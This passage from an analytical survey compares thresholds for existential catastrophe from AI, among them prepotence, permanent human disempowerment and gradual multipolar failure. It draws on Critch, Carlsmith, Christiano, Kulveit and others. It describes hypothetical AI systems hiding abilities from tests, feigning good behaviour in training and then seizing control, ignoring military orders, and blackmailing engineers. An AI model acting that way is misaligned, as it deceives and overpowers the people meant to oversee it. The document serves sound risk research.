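P(stop) = P(agree) × P(succeed if they agree).

Prepotence depends only on the second factor, people's chance of success once they agree. Suppose they would have a 95% chance of success if they agreed, but only a 1% chance of ever agreeing. They would almost certainly never stop the transformation, yet the AI would not be prepotent. If agreement were certain and success had a 1% chance, the AI would effectively be prepotent, though the overall chance of stopping it would be about the same. Critch thinks climate change is stoppable in this sense, because he says humans would succeed if they all agreed to stop it now.

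The automated economy, in which AI systems run competing firms and states while people live well, is also not prepotent if all the owners could order the machines to stop and the machines would obey. This holds even if the owners will never give the order, perhaps because each country fears that its rivals would carry on without it. People in this position might never regain control over the direction of events, but under Critch and Krueger's definition they can still stop the economy.

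ARCHES describes another version, in which a machine economy could be prepotent even though nobody in particular had decided to deploy it. Idealistic people set up autonomous corporations to make finance or supply chains more efficient and transparent. Similar corporations move into mining, oil and forestry, until together they can sustain and expand an economy without human workers or customers. Humans then have nothing to trade that the corporations need.

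Even after losing their bargaining power, eight billion people in full agreement could still stop the economy by cutting cables and occupying power stations. For the economy to be unstoppable, the corporations would also have to control the means of defending themselves, or people would have to be so dependent on them that stopping was impossible.

How difficult or harmful must stopping an AI be before people count as unable to do it? Critch thinks humanity could probably give up electricity if everyone decided to, though with great difficulty, and he considers this kind of dependence a major way AI could become prepotent. If switching off an AI-run food system would starve two billion people, humanity could physically do it, but few would call it a realistic option. On the web page that introduces *ARCHES*, Critch describes prepotent AI more loosely, as AI that is "impossible or very difficult"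 to turn off through coordinated human effort. This wording covers the food system, but it might also cover any AI as deeply embedded as electricity, including systems that people could give up if they had to.

The unanimity condition fits poorly with Critch's own view of the danger. He thinks extinction is most likely to result from many parties interacting with nobody in particular responsible for the result, which is largely a failure of coordination. The definition can cover this if people fail to agree to stop the machine economy while they still can, and it later becomes unstoppable. The multipolar scenarios Critch published in 2021 follow roughly this order. But an economy that never becomes physically unstoppable is never prepotent, no matter how long people fail to stop it.

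### Unstoppable but survivable

In Settlement, AI systems permanently hold 99% of all resources. People could not take the resources back even if they all agreed to, and using so much of the world's land, energy and materials would almost certainly transform the Earth on the required scale. The AI systems are therefore prepotent. Humans flourish on the remaining 1%, so the systems are survivable, and Critch and Krueger would not call them misaligned.

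They would have to say the same if the humans lived in permanent misery. Lucas Perry, who interviewed Critch for the Future of Life Institute, found it a little strange to draw the line at extinction when some futures are worse. Critch replied that this was why he thought "unsurvivable" was the better word, and that some early readers had preferred "misaligned". *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* also objects that drawing the line at extinction misses some very bad outcomes.

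Critch and Krueger deliberately exclude those outcomes, which Bostrom calls flawed realisations, partly to avoid a debate about which futures are bad enough to count, whereas nearly everybody agrees that extinction would be bad. Prepotence therefore shows that the people in Settlement have lost the power to change it, but not whether that loss is a catastrophe.

An AI that has seized the world is unstoppable, since nobody can dislodge it, but it may not be transformative. If it ruled while leaving the cities, farms and forests much as they were, it would not have transformed humanity's habitat, so it would have a decisive strategic advantage without being prepotent. However, an AI with aims of its own would probably use the planet's resources, and then it would meet both conditions.

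Contained incident is not a case of prepotence, because the operators stop the agents within days. In Late warning, nobody has deployed the dangerous systems yet. They may well become prepotent on release, but the concept describes only the technology, so it leaves out the fact that the people who see the danger have already run out of ways to prevent it.

### Recognising and avoiding prepotent AI

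The impact condition has no unit of measurement. Humans have cleared forests, changed the composition of the air and moved species between continents, and there is no agreed way to add these changes together. The threshold also rises as humanity's own impact grows. In the interview, Critch describes the condition as a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and says one might argue that the internet was transformative. The definition in ARCHES requires much more, since the change must match everything humans have done to the Earth, including both revolutions.

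This vagueness barely weakens the fragility argument, which only needs changes large enough to threaten the conditions for human life. It would be a bigger problem for a government that wanted to ban prepotent AI before anyone built it. ARCHES proposes research into the capacities a group would need to develop such AI. Regulators could use these criteria to decide which developers to audit.

Developers might still fail to recognise what they had built, because they underestimated how a system would interact with the world after its release or because the system concealed some of its abilities. Critch and Krueger note that such concealment would not require any intention to deceive. If people repeatedly rejected systems that displayed dangerous abilities, the remaining ones could be those whose abilities did not show up in tests.

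Critch writes, "We should never make prepotent AI." One objection is that humanity may be unable to follow this recommendation. A permanent worldwide ban would need an enforcer, and an enforcer that nobody could switch off might itself be prepotent. An ordinary treaty would avoid this problem, because people could repeal it if they all agreed. But such a treaty may lapse, and a single lapse could be enough for someone to deploy a system that nobody can recall.

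Another objection is that Critch and Krueger give too little attention to prepotent AI that would be good for people. ARCHES accepts that humans might survive a prepotent AI if its creators took enough care, but asks why anyone would take the risk when they could build beneficial AI that people can stop. In the interview, Critch imagines a system that looks after everyone's health and education forever. He grants that some people would value it, but suspects that losing the ability to stop it might be wrong in itself. He also thinks a failed attempt to build such a system would kill everyone.

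AI that people can stop has dangers too. For instance, it may be easier to use as a weapon because it does what its owner wants. Critch himself says that decentralised forces could easily destroy the world today. Whether a prepotent guardian is worth attempting depends on how likely it is to go wrong compared with how likely humanity is to destroy itself without one. Critch and Krueger give a strong reason to worry about the first risk, but they would also need to estimate the second to show that nobody should ever try.

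### Later use of the term

A few months after ARCHES appeared, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (October 2020) welcomed prepotence as one of several concepts that could make discussions of extinction risk more precise. As of June 2026, Critch's web page for ARCHES still listed introducing the concept of prepotence as one of his two goals in co-writing it.

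Two influential treatments of AI risk published after ARCHES use human disempowerment as the threshold instead. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a six-premise argument that misaligned AI systems will seek power until they have fully disempowered humanity. He puts the chance of such an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats permanent human disempowerment as the step that leads to existential catastrophe, and mentions interactions among many agents as a separate pathway. Disempowerment does not require transforming the Earth, and it can count as a catastrophe even if everyone survives.

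## Permanent human disempowerment as the threshold of catastrophe

Permanent human disempowerment is a loss of humanity's influence over its own future that cannot realistically be reversed, and it can happen even if people survive. The fifth of six premises in Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI is that some of the power-seeking by misaligned systems "will scale (in aggregate) to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity". The sixth reads, "This disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe."

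Carlsmith puts the fifth premise at 40% and the sixth at 95%, each assuming the earlier premises are true. Multiplying his figures for the first five gives about a 5.4% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070, and including the sixth lowers this only to about 5.1%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) still treats his argument as a leading formulation and lists disempowerment and catastrophe as separate premises.

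The fifth premise counts the combined power-seeking of all the systems, so it can hold even if no single AI dominates the rest. Carlsmith compares humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, who have no say in the human world even though no person or institution rules all of it. AI could disempower humanity through a decisive strategic advantage, or through many rival systems that excluded humans from power.

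In Carlsmith's premise, humans lose power to AI systems that seek it in unintended ways. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could reach the same threshold without any coordinated power-seeking, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. So someone can accept the threshold and still reject Carlsmith's account of how humanity would reach it.

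### How the two premises come apart

Carlsmith broadly follows Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, so humanity's loss of power might not count as one if the AI systems in charge went on to create something good. They might converge on the right values as they became more intelligent, or they might be conscious and happy. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence brings good values. He notes that if engineers program an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to conclude that it ought to win.

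A catastrophe can also happen while humans keep their power. People in full control of AI systems could make a cruel ideology permanent or spend the future's resources on something worthless.

When he discusses the sixth premise, Carlsmith restricts it to *unintentional* disempowerment. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, but that people should choose it deliberately and with full knowledge. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* omits this restriction from its version of the premise, so any permanent disempowerment of humanity would count.

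The restriction is reasonable but hard to apply. If thousands of firms each put an AI in charge, every handover is intentional, but nobody chose the combined result. If 60% of voters approved a permanent transfer of power, the other 40% and everyone born later would have had no choice.

"~All of humanity" is also less exact than it looks, because it specifies how many people lose power but not how much they lose. It is also unclear whether a world that one person rules through obedient AI would count. Nearly every human would have lost power, but humanity as a species would not have, since a human would still decide everything. Carlsmith's estimate excludes such cases because it covers only misaligned AI.

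### What people can lose

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes two kinds of power. An agent has *power over* people if it can get them to do things they would not otherwise do, and *power to* if it can do a wide range of things itself. Power over others is not always objectionable. For example, a good basketball coach decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their benefit.

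Bales describes three forms of disempowerment, each of which can occur without the others. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the power to build a good life, including the power to get food and shelter and to form relationships. Disenfranchisement is humanity losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

- *Domination.* An AI system blackmails ten thousand engineers into maintaining its servers one evening a week. They otherwise live as they please, and human governments still run the world.
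- *Incapacitation.* AI-run mines exhaust the groundwater of one region, and the farmers there can no longer make a living. Nobody gives them orders, and humans still decide how the wider world develops.
- *Disenfranchisement.* In a case that Bales describes, humans keep Earth and live well on it while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans have weapons that make an attack too costly, so the AI systems cannot push them around, but humans have no say in most of what happens.

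The first two cases involve limited groups of people. If AI incapacitated all of humanity, disenfranchisement would almost certainly follow, because people who cannot feed themselves are unlikely to direct a civilisation.

Bales uses the distinction between power over others and power to do things to argue that humans do not necessarily lose power when AI gains it. Domination does require someone to be dominated, but a researcher who cures cancer gains money and influence while giving her patients more power to live as they want. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that AI systems will seek power to do things, so showing that humans will lose power as a result requires a further argument.

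One argument for expecting radical disempowerment is that AI systems would seize control of people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales thinks this requires a "Goldilocks zone", in which the systems are strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. Force would also have to serve the systems better than trade, which is often untrue between countries. Another argument is that AI systems would take the resources people live on. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, but it does require the systems to have goals so large and long-lasting that no amount of resources would be enough. Bales considers the evidence for such goals speculative and the likelihood of radical disempowerment unsettled.

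Kulveit and colleagues instead distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In a relative loss, people stay rich, perhaps by owning capital or receiving a basic income, but a growing part of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In an absolute loss, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems might bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people could not afford necessities, even while cheap AI cognition made products such as entertainment abundant.

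The same distinction applies to government. After a relative loss, crime is low, public services work well and people still vote, but politicians depend on AI to advise them on what the law should be and even to tell them what it is. After an absolute loss, the state treats people as a nuisance to manage and governs them by rules they cannot understand.

Absolute disempowerment is roughly what Bales calls incapacitation, and relative disempowerment is roughly what he calls disenfranchisement. The match is imperfect because Kulveit and colleagues' account of relative disempowerment includes a security apparatus that can stop any protest before it starts. People who live under one are arguably dominated as well as disenfranchised, however well it treats them.

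The automated economy, in which AI systems run every firm and state while people live well, is a case of relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues call the economic version "an enormous loss of human potential", even if living standards never fall. They are less sure about the cultural version, which they compare to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who make more elaborate traditional art than ever and have stronger ties between tribes, but are marginal within modern states. They write that this outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself", though it would leave people less able to resist harmful ideas.

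### When a loss is permanent

People often give up influence and later take it back. The preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. Humanity must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. People have meaningful influence if they can, through suitable institutions, shape the goals that matter, challenge decisions and revise the rules under which AI operates, even if they do not supervise every action of every machine.

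Under these conditions, most ways of relying on AI fall short of permanent disempowerment.

| Situation | Do people have influence now? | Is there a realistic way back? |
|---|---|---|
| *Delegation.* AI systems set interest rates, and the government can overrule them | Yes | Yes |
| *Dependence.* A country relies on AI-run farms and would need ten years to train human farmers | Less than before | Yes |
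| *Temporary loss.* AI systems ignore human orders for five years, until engineers regain control | Not for five years | Yes |
| *Permanent disempowerment.* People still vote, but no institution carries out what they decide, and they cannot change this | No | No |

Sienicki and Sienicki use separate quantities for the two columns. One is how much influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is the probability that people will keep or regain meaningful influence after some hazardous process has begun. The scale is conceptual shorthand with no agreed way to measure it, but separating the two quantities is useful. During a temporary loss, influence is low but the probability is high. In Late warning, where rival developers will soon release systems that nobody can align, people still run the world but will probably lose meaningful influence for good. They have therefore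 passed the point of no return before they cross a threshold based on disempowerment.

It is hard to tell whether a loss is permanent while it is happening. Suppose people who have lost control have a 1% chance of regaining it in any given year. They then have about a 63% chance of regaining it within a century, so the loss will probably end. If the annual chance instead starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each year, because the AI systems entrench themselves and people forget how to run things, the chance that people ever regain control is just under 10%. Because the odds are the same in the first year, telling the two situations apart would require finding out whether regaining control is getting harder, for example whether courts can still overrule the systems and whether enough people still know how to operate a power grid. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that a claim of permanence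 needs more evidence than a claim of prolonged disruption.

The disempowerment threshold also depends on what counts as a "realistic" way to regain control. The automated economy is not prepotent if its owners could stop it by all agreeing to, but if their chance of agreeing is negligible, they have no realistic way to regain control and are permanently disempowered. The threshold therefore covers a slow, multipolar case that prepotence excludes, but applying it requires forecasting what people will agree to, perhaps centuries ahead.

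Conquest meets both conditions, since nobody can dislodge the AI. Contained incident meets neither, since humanity's influence over the long term hardly changes.

### Could people be better off without power?

Critics of the sixth premise point out that groups often lose relative power without suffering. The European aristocracy lost much of its influence during the industrial revolution, but many aristocrats grew richer, and almost everyone else gained too. Similarly, humans might live better in a world run by AI systems. They would not need jobs, because they could live off land, shares and savings, as retired people do, and trade these assets with AI systems for whatever they wanted. The law would protect them, as it already protects each individual from the much greater strength of everyone else.

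This argument is weakest where it relies on the law. Kulveit and colleagues think that states protect their citizens largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their people and tend to respond to them less. A state that taxes AI companies and automates its police would have even less reason to care what people want. The aristocrats lost power to other humans, who needed the same food and air and whose businesses they could join. AI systems might still respect human property because they want their own property to be secure, and robbing one group could alarm the others. But this protects people only as long as the systems think the same could happen to them.

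Humans could also lose power without anybody breaking the law. Suppose human-owned capital grows by 3% a year and AI-owned capital by 6%. People's wealth doubles about every 24 years, but if the price of land rises as fast as the AI systems' wealth, the amount of land people can afford halves in about the same time. When something is in fixed supply, a relative loss of wealth can therefore leave people able to afford less of it than before. People who already own land can keep it as long as nobody changes the ownership rules or taxes it away, but they cannot ensure that without influence over the rules.

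Sparrow (2024), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that building AI that reliably cares about people would not be enough. He follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom one party dominates another if it *can* interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does, as a kind owner can with a pet. On this view, people under a benevolent superintelligence would be unfree no matter how well they lived, so disempowerment is bad in itself and not only because it is risky.

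Luck (2025) responds in *Freedom, AI and God* that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. One can agree with Sparrow that domination is a harm and still side with Luck, because a harm can be worth accepting. Bales makes this argument about power that benefits people without being exercised for their sake. Someone with a fatal disease that only the AI can cure might reasonably give up some freedom for the treatment. Sparrow's argument gives people a reason to avoid domination, but it falls well short of showing that domination would destroy most of the future's value.

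Sparrow's standard also poses a difficulty as a threshold for catastrophe. If the ability to interfere were enough, the world would cross the threshold as soon as AI systems became able to overpower people, whatever the systems then did. This threshold would be close to decisive strategic advantage, which also concerns what the holder could do.

A more radical objection is that AI systems might be humanity's rightful successors. Parents do not think it is a tragedy when their children grow up, pursue their own aims and eventually run the world. If AI systems are sentient, the objection goes, it is arbitrary to care only about how much power biological minds hold. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe leaves room for this, because he says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to.

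Permanent disempowerment would differ from children inheriting the world from their parents. Parents are leaving the world anyway, and their children later pass it on to their own children, whereas permanent disempowerment would exclude people who are still alive and all their descendants. Nobody yet knows, moreover, which AI systems, if any, would be sentient or would value anything worth valuing. Carlsmith does not think humans have a deep right to rule over AI, but he worries that people will lose control before they understand what is at stake and can choose well.

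Bales adds that once a large population of AI systems with moral status exists, it might be just for them to have more influence than humans do, but that does not mean people should create that population in the first place. Similarly, a couple with one child can decide not to have ten more, but if they do have them, all eleven have a claim to a share of the inheritance.

Good AI successors might also be the least willing to return power to humans. According to *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), a highly intelligent agent that is virtuous in a broadly Aristotelian sense would choose its own projects and resist arbitrary interference. Such systems might let humans flourish, perhaps in areas suited to human abilities, but whether this continued "would not be entirely up to us".

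### What the settlement case decides

The humans in Settlement flourish on 1% of all resources but are permanently disenfranchised, and their loss is relative rather than absolute. They are permanently disempowered by Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, because they can never influence civilisation's overall direction.

Carlsmith's fifth premise is harder to apply. He considers compromises in which humans share power with misaligned systems, and Settlement could be one of these. He thinks such a situation would already be dire and doubts that it would last, because the systems would have reason to keep gaining power. Settlement, however, is defined as lasting.

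Whether Settlement is a catastrophe depends partly on what the AI systems do with their share. Suppose that value is proportional to resources, that using all of them well is worth 100, and that humans in sole charge would have had a 50% chance of doing so and would otherwise have wasted everything. A human future would then have had an expected value of 50. If the AI systems have a 10% chance of using their 99% equally well, Settlement is worth 1 + 9.9, or about 11, and most of the expected value is lost. If their chance is also 50%, Settlement is worth 50.5, so no expected value is lost. People who think AI successors would do about as well as humans will therefore not consider Settlement a catastrophe, while those who expect them to fill the galaxy with something pointless will rank it among the worst.

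However, value may not be proportional to resources. Bales asks whether morality is "insatiable", meaning that it always requires more resources for good ends if more are available. If it is not, and a few billion flourishing lives are most of what matters, the 1% may be enough even if the AI systems waste the rest.

The security of the human share also matters. If people can defend their 1% and govern it themselves, they control their own lives and communities, which is most of what the argument from self-determination requires. They lack control over everything else, which would include the lives of others if the AI systems are sentient. But if the AI systems could evict them at any moment, they flourish only with the systems' permission, and both Sparrow's objection and the worry about insecurity apply in full.

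Human welfare is initially the same in all these versions of Settlement, so judging disempowerment only by current human welfare would mean treating them all alike. That seems wrong, given how much the versions differ in what they put at risk and what they waste. But it also seems wrong to call a secure settlement beside a flourishing AI civilisation an existential catastrophe just because humans are permanently in the minority. The sixth premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about what disempowerment would probably lead to than as part of the definition of catastrophe. Carlsmith's 95% leaves room for exceptions, and the secure settlement would be one.

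## Catastrophe in slow and multipolar scenarios

Humanity could lose its influence permanently even if no AI system, firm or state ever dominated the others. But a world with many competing powers has many people who might notice and correct a mistake, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe there has to explain why nobody prevents it. Kokotajlo at first avoided this problem by arguing that slow AI development could still produce a single winner.

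### One winner after a slow takeoff

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts Christiano's forecast that the rise of AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He still sees at least a 30% chance that one AI project will become able to take over the world, whether or not it chooses to.

Kokotajlo thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have had a military advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier comparable to a 400-point rating gap in chess, where the higher-rated player wins about 90% of the time. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No state ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries, but if progress were 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months. Technology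 projects often have leads of that length today.

The leader would not have to out-innovate everyone else combined, because it could use whatever the rest of the world published while keeping its own discoveries secret. Kokotajlo doubted that leaks and espionage would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the Americans. Rivals might pool their research, but he thought such a coalition would be harder to run than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

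In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead measured in years with a lead measured in ideas. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival discovers 30 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead, a tenth of the 30 years it needs for a decisive strategic advantage. If everyone then makes discoveries ten times as fast, the lead it needs falls to three years. But the rival can now find 90 ideas in 0.3 years, so the leader still has only a tenth of the lead it needs. To stay three years ahead, it would have to hoard 900 ideas, which is hard if most of its progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use.

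Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive strategic advantage becomes less likely the more projects share in AI progress, but he did not rule it out. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one corporation to gain such an advantage. A corporation could also gain control of a powerful state without fighting it, for instance through AI-assisted lobbying. But by then he thought the most plausible disaster was a version of one Christiano had described, in which no single project has to win.

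### Failure without a dominant system

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) tells two stories. In one, AI greatly improves people's ability to reach goals they can measure quickly, but does much less for the goals they actually care about. For example, a campaign can discover by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants.

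Institutions would therefore pursue measurable substitutes for what people want. A police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers merely convinced them that they were succeeding. People would correct such failures for a while, but as the systems became more complicated, they would need AI to make the corrections too, and that AI would also pursue something measurable. Countries that slowed down would fall behind. People might never agree that things had gone wrong, partly because for some time they really would be getting richer.

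Christiano's story requires AI to improve much faster at measurable tasks than at helping people judge what they want. That is plausible, since trial and error works best with quick feedback, but he does not estimate how large the gap will be. With a smaller gap, institutions might remain about as flawed as they are now.

In the other story, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Such a system has good reason to perform well in training, so developers could select it without meaning to. Testing for good behaviour may only favour systems that are good at appearing well behaved. These systems would make themselves useful until society depended on them too heavily to recover if many failed at once. At that point they would gain more by taking control than by cooperating. A war or a serious cyberattack might start a cascade of failures. Christiano also describes a version without violence,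 in which military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

Like Carlsmith's correlation advantage, this second route requires AI agents that seek power, but it does not require a leader among them. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such agents.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction without power-seeking agents, and no single human or machine is the cause. A process is agent-agnostic if the roles people or machines occupy explain it better than their individual characters do. It is robust if replacing any one of them would make little difference. A traffic jam is an example, because it would still form if any one of the drivers were replaced.

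In Critch's stories, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Kulveit and colleagues quote a version he published with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2023. Companies automate their internal decisions to work faster, then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because those deals close sooner. The resulting "production web" no longer needs people, much like the machine economy in ARCHES, and eventually becomes harmful.

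Critics ask why a company that does what its shareholders want would end up harming them. This could happen when each company's choices also harm the others. Suppose each of 100 firms can gain $2 million a year by removing a human safety check, but each removal causes $50,000 of damage to every firm, including the one that removed it. Whatever the others do, a firm is $1.95 million better off without its own check. But if all 100 remove their checks, each gains $2 million and loses $5 million. Every shareholder would prefer a rule that kept the checks, but no firm can create that rule alone.

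Perfectly obedient AI could therefore still contribute to a disaster. But governments already regulate pollution, which has the same structure, so Critch's stories also require regulation to fail. It is most likely to fail if companies can move abroad or if rival states fear falling behind. In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He thought the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. These figures are his personal judgement, and few of the premises behind them are easy to check.

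### Many small harms and one collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

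Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake content has made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

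This scenario still has a decisive moment, but a healthier society might have survived the same cyberattack. Preventing that attack would not have helped for long, because another shock would have followed. Kasirzadeh therefore wants regulators in many sectors to monitor how harms combine, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse could be global, but not why it would be permanent. A blackout long enough to destroy the industrial economy would also shut down most AI systems, so the survivors would at least have no machine competitors while they rebuilt.

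Permanence is easier to explain if the AI systems keep working. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents, and shows one route to it in a flowchart. In this route, which doesn't require anything to break down, capable AI comes into widespread use and displaces workers until people cannot afford to meet their basic needs.

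### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues, whose paper also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, give the fullest explanation of why a series of small changes might add up to a permanent loss. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people.
2. AI will remove most of that need.
3. Competition rewards firms and states that replace people with AI.
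4. Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
5. The combined loss becomes irreversible.

If all five premises are true, AI permanently disempowers humanity. No AI system has to disobey anyone or want power for this to happen.

The evidence that institutions need people is strong. Labour has received about 60% of US national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. The economy therefore consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Even a dictator needs officials and soldiers who will carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do. They argue that authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped both countries become democracies two generations later.

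Culture has faced a similar limit, because beliefs that ruined a community usually disappeared with it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, calls this a great point. If machines can create and spread ideas without human help, an ideology could survive even after destroying its believers.

How institutions would behave once they no longer needed people is less certain. Oil-rich states are the closest comparison, but they differ from one another. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, perhaps because it already had strong institutions. Dependence on citizens may therefore matter more for creating good government than for preserving it, which would be encouraging for countries that are already democratic. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so its example shows only what happened when a state became less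 dependent on its citizens, not what would happen if it stopped needing them.

The claim that AI will remove the need for people is a forecast. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. AI might also be able to do the jobs that displaced workers would move to. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which the share of tasks that only humans can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. This result depends on the assumption that full automation will happen. If a few essential tasks still required humans, or if people insisted on human nurses and judges, wages for that work could stay high and institutions would still need some of the population.

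Competition could make it hard to resist replacing people with AI. A company that waits for human approval is slower than one that doesn't, and governments tax and regulate human labour much more heavily than software. States also face pressure from military rivals. People have less reason to train for a job they expect AI to take over, which makes them even easier to replace.

The change would not require most firms to abandon human approval. Suppose firms that operate without human approval start with 10% of the market and grow by 10% a year, while the rest grow by 2%. After 30 years, the first group would have just over half the market, even if no firm had changed its policy.

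However, governments decide which ways of competing are legal. If every firm had to have human approval, none would lose business to rivals by having it. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect them to be mainly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the more people gain by evading it. A country that rejected the rules might also gain the strongest economy. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether rival states can agree on limits and verify compliance.

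Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread through the same connections that might let one part of society repair losses in another, such as the state's power over companies or the public's influence on the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both laws and public attitudes. A remedy can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, while the government no longer depends on their taxes.

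A simple calculation shows how much reinforcement the argument requires. Suppose each point of influence people lose causes them to lose *k* more points through its effects on other institutions, and each of those points does the same. An initial loss of 10 points then grows to 10/(1 − *k*), which is 20 points if *k* is 0.5 and 100 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is at least 1, the losses continue until people have no influence left. But if each loss provokes enough resistance to win back half of it, *k* is −0.5 and the total settles at less than 7 points.

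Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate anything like *k*, and they list measuring these feedback loops as a task for future research. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both them and Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes matters worse. This is a serious gap because, if connections between institutions can spread both harm and help, their existence does not show that harm will outweigh help. Kulveit and colleagues also need to claim that the incentives to adopt AI are similar everywhere, so that no institution stays healthy enough to rescue the others.

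The claim of irreversibility has the least direct evidence. Past tyrannies relied on people, so they could fall when people stopped cooperating. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that harms too many people risks a coup or a revolution. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated police and armies would remove this check, since they might never refuse an order.

No government has ever had such forces, so history offers only indirect evidence of how much they would matter. East Germany had one of the most extensive secret police services in the world, but its regime still fell in 1989, partly because the security forces held back from attacking large demonstrations and border guards opened the crossings in Berlin. This fits the claim that human discretion limits what states can do. It also suggests that a gradual loss of influence remains reversible as long as enough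 of the weapons' operators are human.

### Would people see it coming and stop?

If AI systems are loyal to their users, everyone could have an adviser that foresees where events are leading better than any human expert. Such advisers would warn people before it was too late. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless considers gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario, even if developers align AI with its users. He expects people to hand over more and more power voluntarily.

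The 100 firms above show how this could happen. A loyal adviser would tell each firm to remove its safety check, and that would be good advice as long as the others were free to do the same. An off switch has the same limitation, because it does not help a firm that would go bankrupt if it were the only one to use it. A 2025 research project by GideonF examined paths to permanent disempowerment even with AI that people can shut down.

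But AI advisers could also help their clients cooperate with one another, by proposing a treaty, working out how to compensate the losers and helping to detect cheating. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend AI delegates that represent people's interests, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining. So the objection is partly right, and loyal AI would make a multipolar catastrophe less likely. How much less likely depends on whether AI improves people's ability to cooperate before competition takes away their power to enforce an agreement.

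Jedlička thinks people would resist even without such advice. Disruptive technology has often provoked organised revolt, such as the Luddites' machine-breaking in 1811 and 1812 and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules about AI. Many workers whose jobs are now at risk are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. Jedlička also expects a powerful bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it, which could lead to serious conflict between the two groups.

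People would respond to what they expected AI to do, as well as to what it had already done. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause it to fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the belief that AI will soon surpass humans could transform politics before AI does so. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a "social singularity".

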